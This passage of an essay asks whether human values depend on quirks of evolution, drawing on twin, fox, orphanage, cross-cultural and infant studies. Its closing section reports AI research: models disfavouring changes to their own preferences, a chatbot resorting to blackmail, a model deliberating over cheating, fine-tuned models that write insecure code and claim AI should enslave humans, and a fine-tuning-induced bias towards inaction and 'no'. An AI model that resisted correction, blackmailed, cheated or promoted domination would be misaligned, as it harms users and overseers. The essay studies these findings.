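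Byrnes gives the example of Alice, whose inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarianism. She isn't authoritarian as a child, because she has never heard an argument for it. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, so she is much more likely to come across ideas that appeal to her. Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward could have this effect. He likes a brand of chocolate, a river, his neighbour and thousands of other things, and obviously has no gene for each of them. He guesses that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

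These replies largely answer the objection from heritability, although several thousand lines of code could still contain many quirks. A 2012 twin study that Miller himself worked on supports Turner's point about mathematical ability. It found that how much people talk and text on mobile phones is heritable.

Miller has a good answer to the claim that what isn't in the genome must be learned in the ordinary sense. He cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who argued that the genome doesn't have to specify everything because development can depend on regular features of the world. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Similarly, selection could have shaped a detailed mechanism for, say, choosing friends that develops only when a child has other children around.

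Twin studies can't show whether such mechanisms exist, because they measure only differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or disease. The heritability of the number of feet is therefore close to zero, although genes are the reason we have feet. Similarly, if every child were born with the same pleasure in smiles, a twin study would find that it had no heritability, even if a child without it would grow up to be a monster. The weird quirks hypothesis is mainly about features that everybody shares, so heritability is of very little use in testing it.

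Pope infers from the domestication of foxes that inborn rewards differ quite a lot between individuals. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his successors bred only from the tamest foxes, and within about six generations some cubs whimpered for human attention and licked the researchers. If people differ in the same way, their reward circuits vary more than one of Pope's critics assumed, yet most people still turn out decent. But the foxes also suggest that only a few generations of selection can greatly change whose company an animal wants.

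People with Williams syndrome lack one copy of about 25 to 28 neighbouring genes. As children, they typically approach strangers eagerly and are unusually quick to comfort someone who is hurt. They often have intellectual disabilities and many struggle to keep friends, so the deletion does more than make social contact more rewarding.

### Babies in Bucharest institutions

Yudkowsky used the detached lever to argue that loving treatment works only on a brain with the right machinery. We can also ask what happens to that machinery without the treatment.

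Romania still kept tens of thousands of children in institutions in 2000, when Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. Staff worked in shifts, each looking after many babies, and had little time to play with them. The researchers chose 136 children between 6 and 31 months old and assigned half of them at random to foster families. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the project recruited and paid the families itself. The other half stayed in the usual institutional care, although the authorities later moved many of them to families too. A third group had always lived with their own parents.

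When the children were three and a half, observers judged 49 per cent of the foster children to be securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18 per cent of those in usual care and 65 per cent of those who had never lived in an institution. The researchers had assigned children to foster care or usual care at random, so the foster families very probably caused the difference between those two groups.

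In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported on callous traits in the same children at about age 12. Those who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than those who never had. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys assigned to the usual care, but girls showed no such difference. The difference among boys seemed to depend on how well their caregivers had responded to distress, rather than on the caregivers' general warmth.

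This is weaker evidence than the result on attachment. An effect found in only one sex is more likely to be due to chance, and the ratings came from the children's caregivers, who often differed in kind between the two groups. But the result fits with Hyde's adopted toddlers, and years of neglect very likely had some effect.

Shard theory can explain the Bucharest results. A baby who smiles in an institution seldom gets a smile back, so the thoughts and actions that lead to friendship get little reinforcement. But someone who believes in a specialised mechanism for attachment would also expect it to fail without a regular caregiver, much as a kitten's vision develops badly if one eye is kept shut, so the results fit both views. They do rule out the idea that an ordinary human genome is enough to produce ordinary concern for others in any surroundings. They also show that a bad start doesn't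 usually destroy that concern, since most of these children did not become extremely callous.

### Offers in fifteen societies

Most children have responsive caregivers, but they grow up in very different cultures. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues studied how culture affects fairness by running the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player receives a sum of money, often about a day's wages, and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, and get nothing otherwise. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible.

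In the ultimatum game, university students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent and often reject offers below 20 per cent. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was 26 per cent, and players refused only one of 21 offers. In Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt whales in large crews and have elaborate rules for dividing the meat, the average was 58 per cent. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift obliges a person to repay it and lowers their standing.

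Age, sex and wealth explained little of how individuals played. Offers were higher in societies that bought and sold more in markets and whose livelihood depended more on working together outside the family. People seemed to apply the rules of a familiar activity to the unfamiliar game.

Hardly any of this variation can be genetic, so what counts as a fair division depends heavily on culture. This variation in the details of human values only partly supports the minimal version of the hypothesis, because it comes from history rather than evolution. It is also evidence against the view that evolution gave people one precise sense of fairness. However, no society behaved as if its members cared only about money, and the average offers all fell between a quarter and three fifths of the total. Either some inborn reward keeps people within this range, or all fifteen societies reached it independently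 because they faced similar problems of living together. The results of the games are consistent with both explanations.

### Everyone here is human

Any two people differ at only about one in a thousand positions in their genomes, and a rare mutation adds hardly any more differences. All the cases so far therefore come from the range of learning processes that humans have, which Pope concedes is small.

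Survival also limits which differences we can study. A mutation that greatly changed the brain's basic structure would usually kill the embryo, leaving no adult to study. We can observe only changes that leave a person able to live, learn and take part in a study, and these changes probably leave most of the process that forms values working.

Removing one thing at a time can also be misleading. Suppose any one of sight, hearing or touch is enough for a child to learn to care about others. Blind children, deaf children and children with no sense of touch would all learn to care, so each sense would look unnecessary, but a child who lacked all three would never learn. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to campaign for blind people and for women's right to vote, so losing two of these senses evidently doesn't prevent someone from caring about others. But she had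 more than a year of seeing and hearing first, and afterwards she had touch, a devoted teacher and language. An AI may start without any of a child's senses or inborn rewards.

None of these people had to work out human values alone, either. Someone who has never felt pain learns the word "pain" from people who have, and repeatedly hears from parents that hitting hurts. A person with psychopathy also learns from others which acts are wrong. We have never seen what a society of such people would value after a few generations with nobody else to learn from.

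## Tests for mental specialisation to ancestral life

If natural selection adapted the human mind to foraging, ordinary people today should still reason best about the problems foragers faced most often. They should also learn some things more easily than others, even when nothing in their own lives explains the difference. Psychologists can look for such signs without waiting for an accident or a rare mutation.

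Leda Cosmides and John Tooby expect to find many evolutionary quirks in the human mind, left by separate mechanisms for problems such as avoiding snakes, choosing a mate or catching cheats. They argue that an all-purpose learner would have to discover by trial and error what counts as success, and a forager who learned about snakes that way would often die first. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker lists separate "intuitive theories" that people use to think about objects, places, living things and other minds, along with emotions such as guilt and gratitude that help them cooperate.

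Their critics accept that the mind has some inborn features. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn even some of their ways of thinking from other people, much as they learn to read. Her examples include how to imitate and how to work out what somebody believes. In her account, genes supply a stronger general ability to learn, an interest in faces and voices, and a tolerance of company. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute humans' distinctive intelligence mainly to how much information their brains can process.

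The biologist Kevin Laland questions how closely human minds are tied to Stone Age life. Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age* reports his view that hundreds of changes have appeared in the human genome within tens of thousands of years, and that some of them very probably affected the brain. He also argues that people build surroundings that suit them, and that if they were fit only for the life of more than 10,000 years ago, their numbers should have fallen when they moved into cities. But population is a poor test of whether minds suit city life. Deaths exceeded births in London for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, mainly because of disease, and the city grew only because people kept moving in. Even if some of the evolution that shaped human values happened after farming began, those values would be no less accidental.

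### Cassava and tattoos

Much of the dispute concerns a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right. Many choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

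Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, gave students the same puzzle inside a story. They had to enforce the law of an imaginary tribe, under which a man who ate cassava root had to have a tattoo on his face. Only married men had tattoos, and the tribe reserved cassava, an aphrodisiac, for them. Each card stood for one man and showed what he was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. About three quarters of the students correctly turned over the cards for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In another version, the rule was only an observation that men who ate cassava had tattoos, because both were common in the same area. Only about a fifth of the students got that version right.

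Cosmides tested whether a vivid law might simply help people to think logically by reversing the rule, so that it said that a man with a tattoo eats cassava. The logically correct cards are then different, but a cheat is still somebody who eats cassava without a tattoo.

| Card | Logic, original rule | Logic, reversed rule | Catching cheats, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava | Turn over | Leave | Turn over |
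| Eats something else | Leave | Turn over | Leave |
| Has a tattoo | Leave | Turn over | Leave |
| Has no tattoo | Turn over | Leave | Turn over |

About two thirds of the students still chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, which was logically wrong but would catch cheats. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for social exchange that detects anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement. She and Tooby reason that exchange can evolve only among individuals who can detect cheats. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* claims that two decades of their experiments rule out "every alternative hypothesis we know of".

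*Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) offers an alternative that needs no such mechanism. On their account, people hardly reason about the cards. They interpret the rule, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop once the rule seems worth stating. Then they turn over the cards that bear on what they thought of. The rule about D and 3 brings to mind a card with a D and a 3, so people choose the D and the 3. A law brings to mind somebody breaking it, so they choose the cards that could reveal an offender.

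If this is right, people should also solve the puzzle when nobody is cheating, as long as the exception comes easily to mind. Sperber and colleagues told some participants that a card-printing machine had been printing the wrong letter behind the number 6. The man who repaired it announced that a card with a 6 on the front now had an E on the back. More than half correctly chose the 6 and the letter that wasn't E, although the rule concerned only letters and numbers. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) then showed that the same rule could produce either pattern of choices, depending on what the story made relevant. This was true both of rules that described a fact and of rules that imposed a duty.

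In 2000 Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied that this explanation leaves out the most important step, because it doesn't explain why a man eating cassava without a tattoo comes easily to mind. They thought the mechanism for exchange was the reason. They also found that people could pick out cheats when the story contained no "if" and only described what two traders wanted from each other. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answered that such puzzles are no longer versions of Wason's task. If people already know from the story what a cheat is, they only have to sort the cards into possible cheats and everyone else, which is trivially easy. Sperber and Girotto recommended that psychologists give up the task. Sperber himself believes that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, so he had no general reason to reject this one.

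The best evidence for a separate mechanism for reasoning about exchange comes from a man called R.M., who had damage to several brain regions that deal with emotion and social life. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues gave him puzzles about exchange and puzzles about safety, such as whether people doing something dangerous had taken the right precaution. The rules in both kinds of puzzle imposed a duty, and other people found the two kinds about equally easy. R.M. solved 70 per cent of the safety puzzles but only 39 per cent of the exchange puzzles. General skill at understanding rules can't easily explain that gap. But R.M. was a single patient, and damage to social brain regions might weaken reasoning about exchange even if that reasoning is learned.

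People are evidently good at spotting rule-breakers, but the card puzzle alone probably can't show why. Even if they have an inborn mechanism for this, it may not be unique to humans.

### Snakes and flowers

Fear is easier to study in animals, whose experience researchers can control. Rhesus monkeys that grow up in a laboratory usually aren't afraid of snakes, while wild ones are terrified of them. In a study published in 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory monkeys videos of another monkey panicking, edited so that the same panic seemed to be a response either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. The monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a similar comparison, monkeys came to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

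In later work by the same researchers, monkeys that could earn food by telling videos apart learned about as quickly with flowers as with snakes. The difficulty in teaching monkeys to fear flowers was therefore not because flowers were harder to notice or learn about in general.

This is good evidence of specialisation, since the monkeys had no reason from their own experience to treat snakes differently. Still, they inherited only a readiness to learn the fear from others, not the fear itself. This is consistent with Turner's argument about the genome, because a crude visual detector could pick out a snake's shape.

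In human experiments, researchers show people a picture several times, each time followed by a mild electric shock, and measure how much they sweat when they see it. The researchers then keep showing the picture without the shock. If people are prepared to fear snakes and spiders, their sweating response should fade more slowly for pictures of those animals than for pictures of, for example, mushrooms. Some early experiments found this. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed the experiments with animal pictures and found weaker support for the prediction than is commonly believed.

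The human results don't negate the monkey results, because sweating at a photograph is a much milder response than terror, and adult subjects have already had years of films and warnings about snakes. But even a strong inborn fear of snakes would give little support to the weird quirks hypothesis. Selection would favour that fear in many animals that snakes kill, and a person without it could still have ordinary values.

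### Babies and a hill

An inborn preference for kindness would matter much more. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a figure with large eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could then reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push but did not bounce after the hinderer's, so the babies may just have liked bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested the two explanations by varying both the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze. The babies preferred the helper when the climber looked steadily uphill, as if it wanted to reach the top, and bouncing mattered much less.

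Other researchers then had trouble finding the preference. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the experiment with animated films and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a much larger attempt, in which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues coordinated 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed the choices of 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49 per cent of the babies who saw a climber chose the helper. Among babies who saw the characters push a lifeless object instead, about 56 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

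Hamlin's group has since found the preference with another story. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies films online in which one puppet dropped a ball and another either gave it back or took it away. The babies looked more at the puppet that gave it back. When the helpful puppet had once behaved badly, or the unhelpful one had once behaved well, the preference became doubtful or vanished. Woo and colleagues also point out that analyses pooling all the published studies, including those that failed to find the preference, still show an overall preference for helpers.

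Pooled results tend to overstate an effect, because small studies that find one are more likely to be published. The 37 laboratories published their plan in advance and would have published any result, so their finding is the better guide to the hill experiment. It can't rule out a preference that appears with other stories or a few months later. By eleven months, though, a baby has spent most of a year around people who fetch things and people who take them away, and could have learned which kind to watch.

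Even the original result would have shown less than many people inferred, because a baby gives nothing up by reaching for a helper, and a completely selfish baby would also benefit from staying near helpful characters. In 2013 Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a puppet that was mean to another puppet if the victim disliked the food the baby liked. If that finding is sound, babies favour those who are good to their own kind, much like Ben-Ami Bartal's rats, and general goodwill must have another source.

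### Einstein and the armadillo hunters

People's ability to do things that no forager needed to do is another sort of evidence. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes humans as adapted to hunting deer on the savanna and then arguing for a bigger share of the meat. He finds it astonishing that Einstein could do physics with a brain like that, and compares this to building the world's fastest car out of jelly.

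Pope thinks the same fact, people's success at physics, counts against Yudkowsky, because a learning process that selection had narrowly fitted to the savanna should do very badly at physics. He thinks evolution gave people a general way of learning and then biased it towards what foragers needed.

Yudkowsky could answer that people do physics badly. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and Newton published his laws of motion only in 1687. Even then, it took an exceptional person with centuries of other people's mathematics to build on. But millions of ordinary teenagers have since learned Newton's laws, which is hard to reconcile with very narrow specialisation. Whether humans are good or bad at physics also depends on what they are compared with, and there is no other animal to compare them with. The evidence seems to rule out a mind that can handle only ancestral problems, but few people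 believe in such a mind, and the evidence does little to help choose between the remaining views.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that foragers needed a brain only slightly better than a gorilla's. He concluded in 1870 that natural selection couldn't explain human intelligence and that some higher intelligence must have guided human development.

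Pinker replies first that foraging demands far more thought than Wallace supposed. He quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon looking for an armadillo in a burrow many yards long. They smoked the burrow and sealed its other exits, then dug several holes without success. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it to make the knot rattle. Others listened with an ear to the ground and marked where they heard it. They measured the vine along the surface, dug where it ended and found the armadillo at once.

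Pinker's second reply is that people reuse old abilities for new subjects. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred or that a light went from green to red. Children make up such extensions themselves. One used "behind" to mean "after" when asking, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" Pinker thinks these metaphors are useful because the logic carries over. An object that moves from X to Y is no longer at X, and a house that passes from Michael to Lisa is no longer Michael's. Similarly, a place works like the value of a variable and a push works like a cause, so a mind that can reason about places and pushes, and combine such thoughts, already has the basic parts of scientific reasoning.

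This would explain why people can do physics and why they find it hard. Pinker notes that people's untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval theories more than Newton's. But a general learner would also understand new things more easily by comparing them with familiar ones, so the metaphors fit Pope's view about as well as Pinker's.

### One larger brain or many new parts

Cantlon and Piantadosi criticise the whole search for special human mechanisms. Different researchers have named different abilities as the single key to human thought, including grammar, imitation, understanding other minds and detecting cheats, and they can't all be right. Somebody could propose a separate adaptation for each ability, but a theory that adds an adaptation whenever people turn out to be good at something doesn't predict much.

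They propose instead that selection increased the amount of information the human brain can store and pass between its parts. This predicts that other animals will have some success at nearly everything humans do, but will do worse than humans even on simple tasks with no connection to ancestral life. In one such task, an animal finds food by choosing the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and chimpanzees about 2,200. Six-year-old children needed about 100, though they are very unlikely to have evolved a mechanism specifically for this task.

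A larger capacity can also produce new kinds of thinking. Suppose a learner sees the letters *abbabbabb*. It can memorise all nine, or notice that the sequence is *abb* three times, which takes less memory and also predicts what comes next. For a very short sequence, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner would do best to memorise it. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, rules became worth finding only when the learner could hold more than four or five items at once. A small increase in memory could therefore lead an animal to start finding rules in sequences it would previously have memorised.

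This is the simplest available account of why humans can do mathematics and chimpanzees can't, and it fits Pope's picture well. But it mainly addresses how humans differ from other primates, and many specialised mechanisms could be much older than those differences. For example, monkeys share our wariness of snakes, and a larger brain would not have removed it.

The genetic evidence is also less decisive than Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest. They say that twin studies fail to support special mechanisms for language or for detecting cheats, but twin studies would miss any mechanism that everybody has. Pinker predicted that geneticists would find many genes that selection had favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or social life. His leading example was FOXP2, a gene whose mutations damage speech. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues compared a more varied set of human genomes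 and found no sign of recent selection on FOXP2, which weakens his example.

### Skills and motives

Evidence about specialised skills bears only indirectly on the weird quirks hypothesis. Even if the critics are right that people reason with a general-purpose mind, people could still want very peculiar things. Someone who excels at chess, cooking and physics might enjoy other people's pain, and no test of reasoning would reveal it. People with psychopathy, for example, can reason well while caring little about others.

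Even the critics leave room for specialised motives. Heyes includes an unusual tolerance of company among the few things that genes supply. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that genetic evidence is growing for circuits that differ between species and affect motivation. They think inborn social biases explain little of what is distinctive about human intelligence, because such biases mostly change what a child pays attention to. But in shard theory, values come from what a child attends to and finds rewarding, so these biases could greatly affect whom a person cares about even if they have little effect on intelligence.

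Some emotions combine a skill with a motive. To feel angry at a cheat, for example, a person has to recognise one. If the genome supplies a mechanism that recognises cheats, it can connect that mechanism directly to anger. If people instead learn what cheating is, inborn circuits need some way to connect the learned concept to anger, perhaps with the help of a predictor like the one Byrnes proposes for salt. Evidence for specialised skills would therefore make finely specified motives somewhat more plausible.

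Motives may also be harder to retrain. Pinker observes that people in modern organisations slip back into favouring relatives and friends and deferring to whoever has power, although they know the rules forbid it. The same people can learn bookkeeping, which humans did not evolve to do. But many of them sincerely think that hiring a cousin is wrong, and the definition of value used here includes what people endorse as well as what tempts them.

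In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested a motive more directly by asking about 600 people how much they did for a brother or sister and how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling. Children can't observe genes, so they need some cue to who their siblings are. An older child can see their mother nursing a new baby, but a younger child wasn't there when an older sibling was a baby and has to rely on having lived with them. When people were asked about an older sibling, both helpfulness and disgust increased with the number of years the two had lived together. When they were asked about a younger sibling they had seen their mother caring for as a baby, both were high however long the two had lived together.

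Familiarity alone does not easily explain why years of living together stop mattering in the second group, or why the same cues affect both kindness and disgust. The answers were self-reported, and upbringing may explain part of the pattern, because parents also teach children how to treat a new baby. Still, this looks like better evidence of a specialised motive than any result from the card puzzles. Selection would favour such a motive in almost any animal that grows up with its siblings.

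Pinker's theory suggests that concern beyond the family may not be very rare either, at least among species clever enough to build a civilisation. Someone who teaches another person to fish still knows how to fish afterwards. Giving such advice takes little effort and may feed the other person for years, so a species that lives by its knowledge has unusually good reasons to cooperate with non-relatives. Pinker thinks intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. That would make Yudkowsky and Soares's aliens unlikely, since they became good at mathematics before they lived in larger groups. But humans are the only known example of such a species, and trading advice depends more on remembering who owes whom than on affection.

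## What AI systems show about acquiring human values without human evolution

AI systems seem to offer a test that animals and unusual people couldn't. Blind people, people with psychopathy and the children in Bucharest all had human genomes, whereas an AI system has no genome, no body that can get hurt, no parents and no inborn pleasure in company. If such a system came to care about people anyway, the quirks of human evolution could hardly be necessary for caring about them.

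Language models, the best-known of these systems, learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of examples, or reward answers that people rate highly, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. People wrote most of the text and supplied many of the ratings, so a model may copy human values without going through anything like the process that produced them in people. In that case, the model provides little evidence about how easily human values could arise in a system that had no humans to copy.

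Kind behaviour in a language model is weak evidence that concern for others develops easily in any learner, because the model could learn such behaviour from its training text even if concern requires human quirks. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of kind behaviour is 0.9 if concern develops easily and 0.8 if it requires those quirks. Observing kind behaviour then raises the odds that concern develops easily by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

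Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". A company trains its chatbot until it says it is friendly, so in their view the statement is very weak evidence of what is happening inside. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could doubt anybody in this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't believe that without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we already know that the coworker is human and that human coworkers hardly ever poison each other. But the point about imitation also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own evidence. If copying explains why one chatbot is friendly, it could equally explain why another resorts to blackmail, which people do in many stories.

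Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a talk in December 2025 that AI training differs from natural selection because models learn by copying human text. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it. A language model has already learned human concepts of good and bad in pretraining, and fine-tuning can build on them. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that such systems will have alien motives. In one transcript from OpenAI research, a model deciding whether to cheat on a task kept repeating words such as "illusions" and "marinade" for no obvious reason. But he thinks that people who treated the bizarre early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a warning should also take into account the normal behaviour of later assistants.

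### What a model knows, states and does

A model can know what people value without stating those values as its own, and it can state them without acting on them when conditions change. A study that measures only knowledge, stated values or behavior is often taken as evidence about the other two. Knowledge is the easiest of the three to acquire. Offenders with psychopathy know which acts other people consider wrong, and a language model would struggle to predict what people say next in a family argument without similar knowledge.

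Models' statements are harder to interpret because developers train models to say some things and avoid others. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* put moral dilemmas to two chatbots, which sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences but picked an option when asked again. It isn't obvious which reply is better evidence about the model.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to get past single answers by looking for a pattern in thousands of them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models, many times over, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. From the choices they estimated a score for each outcome. In their statistical model, the probability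 of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)],

where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' choices were also more consistent. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it picks the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 per cent of the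 time.

The choices of large models are far from random, but a consistent ranking can still be a terrible one, and a model can copy its consistency from the text it was trained on. The rankings of different models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, twenty models with similar values are not twenty independent cases, just as twenty mammals that inherited a trait from one ancestor are not.

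Their experiment with money seems to show a clear case of copying. They offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum that arrives after t months is worth 1/(1 + kt) of what it would be worth now. If k is 0.1, waiting one month reduces the value by 9 per cent, but waiting a sixty-first month reduces what is left by only 1.4 per cent. People also discount the future roughly like this. GPT-4o doesn't age or pay rent, so it has no obvious reason to discount this way, and it probably learned to do so from people.

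Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles a person refusing a pill that would make them less good, and minding such a change is part of having a value. But the models may have learned this response from human writing, which often describes people who don't want to be brainwashed. Mazeika and colleagues add that their result doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

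### Ten American lives

The most widely repeated finding of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A slight preference can produce a ratio this large. The researchers assumed that the model's score for N lives in a country is a × ln N + b. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then scores the same as ten American lives, because 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46. The less the score depends on the number of lives, the larger the ratio a small difference between countries produces.

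Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the way the question was asked had produced the preference. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could also change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

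GPT-4o's preference for some countries may be a habit that shows up when it must choose but not when it has a neutral option. Similarly, a person who has to call a coin toss might usually call heads without caring how the coin lands. By the definition used here, such a habit isn't a value. It could still matter, because a system that decides where to send the only ambulance has no neutral option. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with all 500 outcomes, so the finding that larger models choose more consistently may well hold despite their criticism. But it would be rash to infer any particular value from one questionnaire.

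### Advice that leans towards doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people. In their first study, 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In dilemmas that set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 474 people confirmed this and also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so a model could advise against doing something and, when the question was reworded, advise against refraining from it. Both biases appeared again in a third study with 491 people, which used everyday problems from Reddit.

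The altruism is less impressive than it looks, since a chatbot that recommends a sacrifice gives up nothing itself. The biases are more informative. When Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without fine-tuning, they found that the biases probably came from the fine-tuning rather than from human writing. People also tend to prefer inaction, as PsyPost notes in its report on the study, but developers seem to have exaggerated this tendency by training the model to fit their idea of a well-behaved chatbot. They also seem to have introduced a preference for "no", which Vanessa Cheung told 404 Media was quite surprising because humans don't show it.

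The models have mostly recognisable values with a few odd details, which is close to what opponents of the weird quirks hypothesis would expect. The odd details are also slight evidence that values may be sensitive to how a model is developed, since presumably no company set out to build a model that answers no to both versions of a question.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Experiments that change a model's training provide better evidence about sensitivity. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave disturbing answers to a selected set of these questions about a fifth of the time, and sometimes claimed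 that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o hardly ever gave such answers.

In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a security lesson, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The code alone therefore did not cause the misconduct, which apparently depended on what slipping such code to an unsuspecting user implied about the assistant's character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that corresponded to a bad character. After harmful fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were when the researchers removed the pattern throughout the fine-tuning. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent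 of the time, without any bad examples.

The bad character seems to come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that similar fine-tuning had strengthened internal features in four models, including ones for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features most relevant to the misconduct, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of its answers, or bring a misbehaving model almost back to normal.

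*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this method relies on complicated manipulations of features that researchers have defined subjectively. But a different kind of evidence also suggests that much depends on what the model had learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could partly predict from it how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterward.

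Six thousand examples are a tiny addition to a model's pretraining data, so these systems' conduct is very sensitive to some small changes. A programmer who spent a month writing sloppy code for unsuspecting customers might become a little more cynical, but would be unlikely to start recommending slavery, so the assistant's good character was evidently much shallower than an ordinary adult's. The values it adopted were still recognisable, however, because they were those of a stock villain, a character the model had learned from people. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that ordinary training already gives models lasting human values, but it does not support the idea that a slightly different training process produces something utterly alien.

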